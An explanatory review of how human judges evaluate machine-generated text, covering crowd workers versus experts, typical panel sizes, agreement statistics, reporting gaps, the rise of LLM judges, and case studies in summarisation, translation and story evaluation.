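# Crowdsourced judges of machine-generated text: how many, from where, and how reliable

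## What human evaluation of generated text involves

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge writing that a computer system has produced, such as a translation, a news summary, a story or the answer to a question. Researchers do this mainly to find out which of several systems writes better, and sometimes to find out what a system gets wrong. Papers also call the judges raters, annotators or evaluators. Researchers choose some judges for their relevant training, such as translators, teachers or physicians. Others are crowd workers, who do small tasks for pay on an online platform.

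Judges nearly always assess the text itself, but a study can instead measure whether the text does its job. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) describes a project that generated personalised letters to smokers and counted how many recipients quit. Such tests are slow and expensive, and van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, found only three among 89 papers from two 2018 conferences.

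### A small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two summarisation systems writes better news summaries. She runs both on the same 100 articles, which gives her 200 summaries. She removes the system names, shuffles the order and shows the judges each summary next to its article. Then she adds up their verdicts and checks how much the judges agreed.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is a larger study of the same kind. It had five crowd workers and three experts score each of 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems produced from 100 news articles.

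Researchers have to decide what to ask judges before showing them any summaries. If they ask only whether a summary is good, each judge may interpret the question slightly differently. Fabbri and colleagues asked about four qualities: coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the summary sticks to the facts in the article), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters). One summary said an incident was "caught on camera camera camera", and the experts gave it an average of 5.0 out of 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. A single overall score would have fallen somewhere in between, without showing that the problem was fluency.

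The labels studies use for qualities of text have no standard meaning, which makes the studies hard to compare. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey of 165 papers that together used 204 such labels. The surveyors reduced these to 71 distinct criteria and found that "fluency" alone covered 15 different things.

### Three forms of judgment

On a rating scale, the judge reads one summary at a time and gives it a number, often from 1 to 5. The researcher averages the numbers and might find that system A scores 3.9 and system B scores 3.7. The scores give some sense of absolute quality, since a system that averages 1.5 is bad however its rival scores. But judges use the scale differently, and one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. Van der Lee and colleagues found that the five-point scale was the most popular instrument in the 2018 papers they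 reviewed, but they recommend seven points and more than one question per quality, because a single question gives a judge few ways to register a small difference.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees A's and B's summaries of the same article side by side and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Judges don't need to share an idea of what a 4 means, and Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that in some cases they agree more in this format. But the result doesn't show how good either summary is, and the winner may still be bad. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of systems. Two systems need one comparison per article and sixteen need 120, so comparing every pair in SummEval would have meant 12,000 comparisons for each round of judging instead of 1,600 ratings.

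Researchers can count individual judgments or the majority vote on each article. In *Global Voices* (2019), three workers compared two summaries for each of 30 articles. One kind of summary won 63 of the 90 judgments and the majority vote on 22 of the 30 articles. Suppose the researcher with 100 articles counts majorities and finds that A wins 58. She should not announce a win yet, because a fair coin comes up heads at least 58 times in 100 tosses about once in fifteen tries.

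The third form is error marking. The judge highlights each faulty passage, labels the kind of fault and often rates its severity, and the researcher computes a score from the marks. Translation researchers have a well-known scheme for this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Error marking shows the researcher specific problems to fix, such as a system that keeps getting names wrong, but it is expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues describe one protocol for checking factual accuracy that took a judge 20 to 30 minutes per 300-word text and cost about $30 a text.

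The rating method can change the result. For several years, judges in the main annual machine translation contest scored translations from 0 to 100. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, those scores often put human translations below machine output, but human translations came out ahead when expert judges marked errors under MQM. The judges changed along with the method, so the reversal can't be attributed to the method alone.

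### What "sample size" means

The size of the study can mean the number of texts (here 200 summaries), the number of judges per text, or the pool size, which is the number of different people who take part overall.

Suppose the researcher wants three ratings for each of her 200 summaries, or 600 judgments in total. She could have three people rate every summary, or recruit 300 people to rate two each. Either way she can truthfully write "three judges rated each summary", and a careless reader won't see how different the two studies are. If only three people do the rating, one unusually harsh judge supplies a third of the ratings in every average, and the result may reflect the taste of those three. Individual quirks largely average out across 300 people, but hardly any of them get enough practice to use the scale consistently.

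The number of judges varies widely between studies. The Bengali study *Bangla Key2Text* (2026) used three people in total to evaluate its generated texts. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), which had people compare generated software interfaces, also used three judges per item, but drew them from a pool of 428. Pool size is hard to interpret without the workload. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people evaluated machine-written feedback on stories, and each judged about 90 items.

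Papers are often vague about these details. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had pairs of academics read papers on language technology and independently record the numbers for each judging or labelling task. Even with a written guide, the two readers recorded the same number of judges per item for only 68% of tasks, the same pool size for 73%, and the same total number of items for 49%.

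### Experts looking for faults, readers giving impressions

Van der Lee and colleagues distinguish two designs. In an expert-focused study, a few trained people (one to four, in their sample) examine the texts. In a reader-focused study, a larger group of ordinary readers, typically ten to sixty, say what they think of the texts. For the news summaries, the researcher could hire two former editors to check every claim against the article, or ask sixty newspaper readers which summary they prefer.

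Questions about how well a summary reads and whether it is accurate may well get different answers, because a summary can be pleasant to read and wrong. Van der Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts caught problems that general readers missed, but the experts' verdicts predicted readers' reactions only to a limited extent. On balance, they recommend large reader-focused studies. That seems right for finding out whether the public will like a text, but less convincing for catching a wrong date in a summary, which a casual reader has no reason to doubt. They also note that most of the expert-focused papers had their experts fill in rating scales, which wastes the experts' skill at finding faults.

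A study can use crowd workers without being reader-focused. SummEval gave its crowd workers the same instructions as its experts and had them judge the same four qualities, though they lacked the experts' background.

### How a task marketplace works

Most of the older evidence about crowd workers comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). A requester, Amazon's term for a person or company with work to hand out, divided the work into small self-contained tasks and set a reward for each. Requesters could limit tasks to workers who met certain conditions, such as living in a given country. Workers browsed the list, previewed tasks and chose which to accept. Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip a task if they thought the pay too low for the effort. Once a worker submitted an answer,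 the requester had 30 days to approve it, which released the payment, or reject it. After that, the system approved it automatically.

For the summary study, the researcher would have posted 200 tasks with one summary in each and set the number of workers per task to three. That setting fixed the number of judges per text but not the total number of judges. Workers chose their own tasks, so the same three people might have done all 200, or 600 people might have done one each. This makes the number of judges in *Global Voices* unclear. The paper gives its result as a share of "90 workers", but 90 is 30 articles times three workers each, so fewer than 90 people took part if anyone judged more than one article.

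### What agreement measures

Once the verdicts are in, the researcher wants to know whether her judges saw the same thing. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the judges gave the same answer. Here are two judges choosing between systems A and B on ten articles:

| Article | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
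| Judge 1 | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| Judge 2 | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | B |
| Same? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

They match on eight articles out of ten, so percentage agreement is 80%.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. The table holds ten As and ten Bs, and two verdicts drawn from it at random differ 53% of the time. The judges differed 20% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62. Suppose instead that both judges had chosen A on eight articles and split on the other two, one each way. Percentage agreement is still 80%, but with eighteen As and two Bs a random pair differs only 19% of the time, so alpha drops to about −0.06, meaning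 the judges agreed no more than they would by chance. Kunilovskaya and colleagues ran into this problem when their readers agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a paper stated its judges' country of origin, but with an alpha of −0.05, because almost no paper did. On rating scales, alpha can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Van der Lee and colleagues advise reporting percentage agreement alongside a chance-corrected figure, which is sensible because each leaves something out.

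Agreement among judges does not show that they are right. In SummEval, the crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.49 and the experts 0.41. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, with one another's first-round scores in view, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that gain probably came from correcting mistakes and some from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

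Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the crowd workers were quite consistent among themselves. Their scores varied with the article, but differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained only about 1% of the variation, no more than expected by chance. For the experts, those differences explained 18% to 34%. A panel like that crowd could therefore produce scores that look reliable but don't show whether one system is better than another.

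### Why researchers still ask people

Automatic scores are free and instant, but they can match human judgment poorly. The best known for text, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a reference, usually written by a person, so a good summary in different words scores badly. Fabbri and colleagues compared how such scores and their experts ranked systems, on a measure where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The result for ROUGE-L, a common variant, was 0.07 for coherence and 0.26 for fluency. The best score they tried reached 0.71 for consistency, but none exceeded 0.40 for coherence.

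Newer automatic scores do better, but mainly when the texts vary widely in quality. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports that, for translations of the ancient physician Galen, one metric correlated 0.85 with expert scores on a text where quality ranged from good to catastrophic. When all the translations were good, the metrics' scores did not separate better ones from worse, and uniformly good translations will become the usual case as systems improve.

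The main alternative to human judges is the LLM judge, a large language model that rates or compares texts. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), an LLM judge's translation ratings correlated with native speakers' ratings at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Human judges using the same rating method typically correlate with each other at about 0.48. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports tasks on which models agree with people as well as people agree with each other, though both levels of agreement are low. For translations of internet memes from Russian, however, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) reports that an LLM judge and three strong neural metrics showed almost no relation to the human verdicts. The three metrics tended to reverse the human ranking even on the meme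 passages alone.

These figures all come from comparisons with people, and they depend on which people are used. Narayanan scored the SummEval summaries with one LLM judge and got an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. The smallest model in the same family, 64 times smaller, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the experts, and its correlation with the crowd workers was also near zero. A researcher who plans to replace human judges with a model still has to decide which judges it should match.

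## How many people judge generated text, from 2005 to 2026

A typical paper that uses people to judge generated text still relies on three or four of them. Large crowd studies have appeared, but they have not replaced small studies, contrary to the common account that online crowds took over from small panels of experts. Several research teams have counted the judges in published papers, so parts of that account can be checked.

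### No counts before 2018

The account assumes that small expert panels were once the norm, which surveys of the early years can't confirm. Gkatzia and Mahamood (2015), in *A Snapshot of NLG Evaluation Practices 2005 - 2014*, sorted 79 papers on complete text-generation systems by type of evaluation. They recorded whether people had rated the texts, but not how many people. Such ratings appeared in 56% of the papers from 2005 to 2008 and in 70% of those from 2012 onwards. Over the same period, the share of papers with tests of whether the text helped readers with a task fell from 24% to 7%. Neither change was statistically significant.

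In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 578 papers from the field's specialist meetings between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation. They recorded 16 features of each evaluation, but not the number of judges.

In earlier decades, many researchers used no judges. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers on text generation, the oldest from 1952, for terms that signal an evaluation. Before 1990, between 38% and 83% of the papers in each five-year period contained none of these terms. In one 1984 paper on machine translation, the evidence of quality was a remark that "several years have already passed in a complete satisfaction of the customers". Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reviewed the 25 papers from the main specialist conference in 1990 and found that none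 tested a hypothesis with numbers. Small expert panels may have been common at some point between then and the first crowd studies, but no survey shows it.

### What the counts show

The earliest counts come from van der Lee and colleagues, who reviewed papers from two 2018 conferences. The median study had 4 judges. One to four experts judged the text in 14 papers (28%), and 10 to 60 readers did in 13 papers (26%). Only 55% of the papers gave the number of judges.

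Those percentages imply that about 50 papers had a human evaluation. The 14 studies with at most four judges and the 13 with at least ten add up to 27, almost exactly the 55% that gave a number, so nearly every study of known size falls into one of these two groups. The median is fragile because it is the largest panel among the small studies, and two more large studies would have raised it to ten or above.

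The same gap appears in a small survey of creative writing by machines, *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021), which lists the judges in 23 papers from 2020 on poems, puns, song lyrics and the like. The survey has a total number of judges for 13 of the papers. Seven of those had two to four judges, and six had between 10 and 154. Four of the seven small groups were not experts, so a small panel can't be assumed to be an expert one.

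*Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (Bojic, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 173 papers published between 2019 and 2023 at five large conferences. Of these papers, 62% used one to five judges, 6% used six to nine, 15% used ten or more, and the rest gave no number. The median was three judges. The review took these size bands from *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), a survey by van der Lee's group, which calls them small, medium and large.

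The most recent counts come from *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies. The median number of judges was again 3. Among the papers where the number was known, 32% had three judges and 20% had two.

| Survey | Papers | Published | Gave a number of judges | Median judges | Small studies | Large studies | Median texts judged |
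|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Lee and colleagues | 89, about 50 with human evaluation | 2018 | 55% | 4 | 28% (1–4 experts) | 26% (10–60 readers) | 100 |
| Hämäläinen and Alnajjar | 23 | 2020 | 22 of 23 | 4, mixing totals with judges per text | 7 of 23 (2–4 in total) | 8 of 23 (10 or more) | not given (range 2–250) |
| Bojic and colleagues | 173 | 2019–2023 | 83% | 3 | 62% (1–5) | 15% (10 or more) | 100 |
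| Mei and colleagues | 284 | 2024–2025 | 77% | 3 | 52% of those with a number had 2 or 3 | not given | 170 |

Neither the medians nor the share of large studies shows growth. Among papers with a known number of judges, 13 of the 27 from 2018 used ten or more, compared with 26 of the 144 that Bojic and colleagues could count. That difference is too large to be chance. The two teams chose their papers in different ways, so the difference doesn't prove that crowds became rarer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they became the norm.

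There is also a strong convention of evaluating 100 texts. Gehrmann and colleagues, who call this number "typical", checked 66 papers from 2021 and found that 48 had a human evaluation, most of them with 100 texts. The median in the latest survey is higher, at 170, but that survey covers only long texts, and the counts range from 10 to 23,040.

### Why the rows are not strictly comparable

The teams surveyed different conferences and kinds of text. Van der Lee and colleagues included translation, which Mei and colleagues left out. Bojic and colleagues included systems that interpret text as well as systems that write it. They found their papers by searching for the phrase "human evaluation", which favours studies that emphasise it. Each team had to leave out papers that didn't report the number of judges, and nobody knows whether those studies were larger or smaller than the rest.

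The bigger problem is that surveyors may record either the total number of judges or the number who judged each text. In *MedHalu* (2024), a study of false statements in machine-written answers to health questions, 30 people worked in ten groups of three, and each group judged 50 question-and-answer pairs. A surveyor could record this as 30 judges in total or three per text. Nine of the 23 papers in the creative-writing survey have only the per-text number, such as "3 per lyric", so the survey's median of 4 mixes the two counts.

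This probably makes crowd studies look smaller than they were, because a surveyor could record a study with three workers per summary as having three judges, even if 200 people took part. Mei and colleagues asked separately for the total number of judges and the number per text, which should have limited the confusion, but their readers could only record what each paper made clear. The figure of three is therefore more reliable as the usual number of judges per text than as the number of people in a study. In 2018 the two numbers were mostly the same, because every judge saw every text in 83% of the papers that gave the relevant figures.

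### What crowd platforms added

Crowd platforms made it practical to use many different judges. *Style Over Substance* (2023) had 377 Mechanical Turk workers make about 5,300 comparisons between pairs of machine-written answers. Each worker did 14 on average and could do no more than 20, a cap meant to ensure variety among the judges. Three people could have done the same number of comparisons over a few days, with nearly ten hours each spent on the interface's 20-second wait before submitting, but they could not have provided the same variety.

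Platforms also made it harder to distinguish experts from crowds. The 30 judges in *MedHalu* came from Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants, but each had at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine. The researchers call them medical experts, which is generous for someone with only a first degree. The study has a large pool of judges but few per text, and it could be classed as both an expert study and a crowd study. It is only one example, and none of the surveys covers medicine separately, so there is no typical figure for medical texts to compare with the others.

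Small studies continued alongside these because a few colleagues or students are easier to organise than a crowd, and because reviewers accept so few judges. Mei and colleagues found no paper that justified its number of texts with a calculation. Researchers seem to use three judges mostly out of habit, and whether three is enough depends on how large a difference they hope to detect.

### Who the judges are, and what goes unreported

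Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers published at leading language-technology conferences from 2023 to 2025. A keyword search and a vote among three language models cut these to 1,891 that seemed to have people judging long generated texts. The team then drew 356 papers from 2024 and 2025, checked them by hand, and removed 72 that didn't belong, leaving 284.

Five readers answered 37 questions about each paper. Twenty of the questions concerned details that another researcher would need in order to understand or repeat the study. The readers trained for three weeks, and at the end the three newer readers matched the two lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51. After that, one person read each paper, and a lead researcher rechecked 105 of them. The readers considered only the first human evaluation in each paper, and they gave credit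 for any mention of a detail, however thin. The reporting rates are therefore generous:

| Detail | Papers that included it |
|---|---|
| Qualities the judges assessed | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Anything about the judges' background | 71% |
| Instructions to the judges | 52% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
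| Any step to ensure the quality of judgments | 22% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Any measure of statistical uncertainty | 10% |
| Removal of poor-quality judgments | 6% |
| A power analysis to set the number of texts | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Mei and colleagues would expect 15 or 16 from most studies, since some details don't apply to every study.

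Some of the 65% of papers that name no recruitment platform presumably had none to name, because the researchers asked students or colleagues. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 judging and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers, and found that 90% included recruitment information. They counted any description of where the judges came from, which is much easier to provide than the name of a platform. Most papers therefore describe roughly what sort of people did the judging, but only about a third name the service that supplied them. The name matters for studies that used a crowd, because the quality of the workers varied between services.

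Among the papers that gave some background on their judges, 50% used people the researchers described as experts in the subject, 31% used students and 13% used the researchers themselves. The readers accepted the papers' own use of "expert". The most common detail was education, given in 48% of these papers, followed by language in 27% and gender in 12%. Only 9% gave the judges' country of residence. Without such details, it can be unclear whether the judges of an English text, for example, were native speakers.

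These figures are another reason to doubt that crowds replaced experts. Half of the papers that describe their judges' backgrounds still claim to have used experts, and many of the other judges were people close at hand. Judges who also wrote the paper have an interest in the result, and readers can't allow for that unless they are told.

Reporting has improved in some respects. An agreement figure appeared in 12.5% of papers in the 2018 sample, 34% of those from 2019 to 2023 and 46% of those from 2024 and 2025. More papers now give the number of judges. However, significance tests appeared in 33% of the papers from 2018, 25% of those from 2021 and 16% of those that Bojic and colleagues reviewed. Gehrmann and colleagues found no power analyses in 48 papers, and Mei and colleagues found none in 284.

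Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then more slowly. In 2022 the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and their human judges, but the team found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement from it. Throughout the period, tasks in which people judged a system's output were less well documented than tasks in which they helped build a dataset. One possible reason is that a dataset's creators expect others to use the labels and ask how they were collected, while a human evaluation often takes up one table near the end of a paper about something else.

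### From people to LLM judges

The other change since 2023 concerns whether people do the judging at all. Mei and colleagues report that the share of long-text papers with a human evaluation is falling. Adding up their counts for each conference gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Long-text papers | With human evaluation | Share of long-text papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% | 19% |
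| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% | 22% |

The share of long-text papers that used human judges fell within a single year, even as the number that used them rose. That number almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, but the total number of long-text papers nearly tripled, and most of the new ones used no human judges. Some of the growth may come from papers in which a model writes long answers but the researchers only need to check the final result, and those never needed human judges. The percentages are also rough, because the language models that sorted the papers were wrong about one in five of those that the team later read.

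Schmidtová and colleagues found no significant trend in their much broader collection, where between 34% and 42% of papers each year since 2018 had a human evaluation. More than half of that collection is about translation, which has well-tested automatic scores and a low, steady rate of human evaluation, so a drop confined to long texts could easily go unnoticed. Their search for terms such as "annotators" or "Mechanical Turk" can also pick up papers that only mention someone else's study. The two results are compatible if human evaluation is steady in the field as a whole but becoming less common in the part that is growing fastest.

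LLM judges have spread quickly over the same period. Schmidtová and colleagues found 19 papers that used them in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. These are low estimates, since the search found only papers in which a model's name appeared next to a word such as "evaluates" or "rates". Mei and colleagues read 284 papers that used human judges and found that half also used LLM judges.

Of the papers with LLM judges that Schmidtová and colleagues identified, 61% also had a human evaluation, and most of those mentioned checking the model's output by hand. Reiter says LLM judges work well in some cases and not in others, and complains that many researchers don't check which case they are in.

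He puts the change down partly to the quality of the texts. Generated text is now almost always fluent, so asking people whether it reads well reveals little, and the remaining problems, such as invented facts or missing information, are harder to spot. He doubts that rating scales suit this work, especially with crowd workers, some of whom may hand the task to a language model. He sees more studies in which knowledgeable people mark specific errors instead. Schmidtová and colleagues' counts only partly support him. Among papers with a human evaluation, the share using error marking rose from 4% in 2015 to 8% in 2025, but the share using rating scales rose from 14% to 29%.

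Researchers also use human judgments to test LLM judges, rather than the systems that wrote the text. Mei and colleagues found that people and models judged the same qualities in 4% of papers at one large annual conference in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. They describe this as a rise, but three points that vary this much don't establish a trend, and the language model that extracted the figures was right about 76% of the time on this question. Such studies need especially careful human judgments, because any errors in them affect the assessment of the LLM judge. Among the papers they read by hand, Mei and colleagues saw no obvious sign that researchers who used people to check an LLM judge described those people any better.

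## Expert judges or crowd workers

An early argument for crowd workers came from labelling, a simpler job than judging generated text. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid Mechanical Turk workers to redo five jobs that already had trusted answers, mostly from experts. The workers rated the emotion in news headlines, scored how similar two words are, decided whether one sentence follows from another, put two events in order, and picked the meaning of "president" in a passage. Ten workers labelled each item, and all 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

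Six experts had rated the headlines for emotions such as anger, fear and joy, and Snow and colleagues measured how closely other ratings followed theirs. Averaged over six emotions, a single expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, and a single worker's had 0.42. The average of four workers' ratings reached 0.59, and the average of ten reached 0.67. About four workers therefore matched one expert on this task, but the number varied a lot by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger or sadness, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short.

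Crowd workers also did well on the other tasks. The average of ten workers' word-similarity scores had a correlation of 0.952 with the reference scores, compared with 0.958 in an earlier study. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their majority vote was right 89.7% of the time, a little below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts. When they chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, the majority differed from the reference answer on only one, where the reference answer was wrong.

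Averaging helps because it reduces the errors particular to each worker. Suppose each worker's rating is the true value plus a personal error plus an error that most workers share. Averaging the ratings of *n* workers cuts the variance of the personal part to 1/*n* of its original size but leaves the shared part unchanged. Ordinary English speakers share few misconceptions about whether a headline is sad, so four of them do well. None of the five jobs involved generated text, however, and workers have more chances to make the same mistakes when they judge a summary or a translation.

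### Summaries

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) had Mechanical Turk workers repeat part of an official summarisation contest. For each of 44 topics, each system had summarised ten news articles in 100 words, and the contest's eight experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu picked eight systems and paid $55 in total to have two workers score each summary.

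One of the eight was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups gave it the highest score for linguistic quality, which makes sense, since a journalist wrote the sentences to be read in that order. For overall quality, the experts ranked it sixth and the workers ranked it first.

Gillick and Liu conclude that workers are unlikely to reproduce expert rankings of overall quality, but their table supports a narrower conclusion. Workers and experts rank the seven systems other than the baseline almost identically. Only one neighbouring pair changes places, and the workers' scores for those two systems differ by 0.04. The workers could tell better systems from worse ones of the same kind. They misjudged the baseline, which read well but chose its content badly, and more workers would probably have made the same mistake.

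The workers were also noisy. Two workers scoring the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average for overall quality. Differences between judges explained 44% of the variation in the workers' scores, and differences between systems explained 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. The experts were also inconsistent. The contest happened to include 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both copies the same overall score only 53% of the time. Part of the gap between workers and experts may come from the task design, because the workers read two reference summaries and never saw the original articles.

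In SummEval (2020), crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with experts' scores, which looks like a more serious failure. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives more detail on what appear to be the same ratings. The workers' most common score was 4 for every quality, while the experts' most common score varied by quality. The workers seem to have formed one general impression and used it to score all four qualities. For factual consistency, their alpha with the experts was −0.35, which is worse than chance, while an LLM judge reached 0.65. On fluency, however, the workers and both LLM judges all had negative agreement with the experts, so that result is weak evidence of a problem specific to crowds.

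*Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2020) reached a much more favourable result, using 50 summaries of posts from a telephone company's customer forum. Workers on the Crowdee platform had to pass a German test and a test on recognising good and bad summaries, and the team discarded any answer that took under 90 seconds. Twenty-four workers judged each summary. Only 46 people took part, so each judged about 26 summaries on average and had time to get used to the task.

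The workers' average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83 for structure and coherence, 0.73 for overall quality, 0.58 for whether the summary repeated itself, and 0.46 for how useful the original posts were. The two sets of scores generally matched more closely when the posts were easy to read and the summaries short. Iskender and colleagues found little improvement beyond five to eight workers per summary, depending on the quality being rated.

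The expert standard in this study was lower than in the contest. The experts were two master's students in linguistics, who often disagreed at first and met to discuss their scores before the team used them. The study measured agreement on individual summaries and did not rank systems, so it can't show whether the workers would have overrated a fluent baseline. Iskender and colleagues point out that the earlier studies gave workers no qualification test. That may explain the different result, but their study also used many more workers per summary, a different language and shorter source texts.

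### Translation

Experts marking errors reversed the results of the main translation contest, but both the judges and the method had changed. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects by having crowd workers and professional translators use the same scale.

They took the contest's 2020 test sets, which had 1,418 segments (roughly, sentences) from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. For each language pair they chose ten sets of translations, including three by people for German and two by people for English. They then compared four evaluations:

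- The contest's official scores, from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators judged the German, and 115 crowd workers judged the English by comparing it with a reference translation.
- Crowd workers' scores from 0 to 6, with one rating per segment. There were 276 workers for German and 70 for English.
- Professional translators' scores on the same scale from 0 to 6, with six translators per language pair and three ratings per segment.
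- Error marking under MQM by six other professional translators per language pair, again with three ratings per segment. A major error cost 5 points, a minor one usually 1, and a hopelessly garbled segment 25.

Freitag and colleagues treat the error marking as the standard. The published rankings allow a comparison by Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

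| Evaluation compared with error marking | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Official contest scores | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professional translators, 0 to 6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The official Chinese-to-English scores are standardised to adjust for harsh and lenient judges. On the raw scores, tau falls to −0.50, and Freitag and colleagues describe the relation as negative.

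For ranking systems, the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. Professional translators ranked the systems almost the same way whether they marked errors or gave a score. In Chinese-to-English translation, the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked one of them second and the other seventh out of ten, and in the official scores the only human translation included came last.

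From English to German, the crowd workers did quite well. Their main mistake was to rank fifth a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. The workers' scores were also close together. They rated the best human translation 0.20 points above the best machine, while the professionals rated it 1.21 points above.

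Freitag and colleagues blame crowd workers for the poor match between the official scores and the error marking, but this explanation applies only to Chinese to English, because researchers and translators produced the official German scores. Those scores did much worse than the crowd workers' scores on the simpler scale. One likely reason is that the official evaluation had fewer than one rating for every two German segments and covered different documents for different systems.

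Using error marking as the standard also assumes that it is right. Two separate groups of professionals agreed with each other and the human translations ranked first, which supports this assumption. On individual segments, though, the two professional evaluations correlated at only about 0.5. The professionals also differed in strictness. From Chinese to English, the harshest took off an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. A few professionals can rank systems reliably over thousands of segments and still disagree about a particular sentence.

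### Stories: Mechanical Turk workers and teachers

Researchers have often relied on crowd workers to evaluate stories, which have no source text to check against. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used Mechanical Turk to judge stories, puns, metaphors and similar texts. In the most common design, three workers rated each of 100 texts on a five-point scale. Thirty-two papers did not report the workers' qualifications, 35 did not report their pay, and 14 did not report the number of judges. All the texts were in English, but only 11 papers mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

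Karpinska and colleagues then tested the common design. They took 200 story prompts from an online writing forum, each with a story written by a forum user. They had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write a story for each prompt, and cut all the stories to at most 150 words. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences, so a working evaluation should have shown a clear gap between them and the human stories.

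#### Filters, days and working times

The first experiments used only the human stories. Requiring an approval rate above 90%, and then at least 1,000 approved tasks, made no consistent difference to scores or agreement. Also restricting the task to workers from English-speaking countries raised alpha from 0.05 to 0.21 for grammar and from 0.18 to 0.27 for relevance, which is still low. Workers from other countries with the same approval record rated the human stories 3.45 for coherence, while workers from English-speaking countries rated GPT-2's stories 3.82. A researcher who compared scores from the two groups could have concluded that GPT-2 wrote more coherently than people.

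The team ran the strictest version on three different days, with new workers each time, and then had another group score the GPT-2 stories. The average scores are in the first four rows below:

| Judges and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
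| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side, human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side, GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

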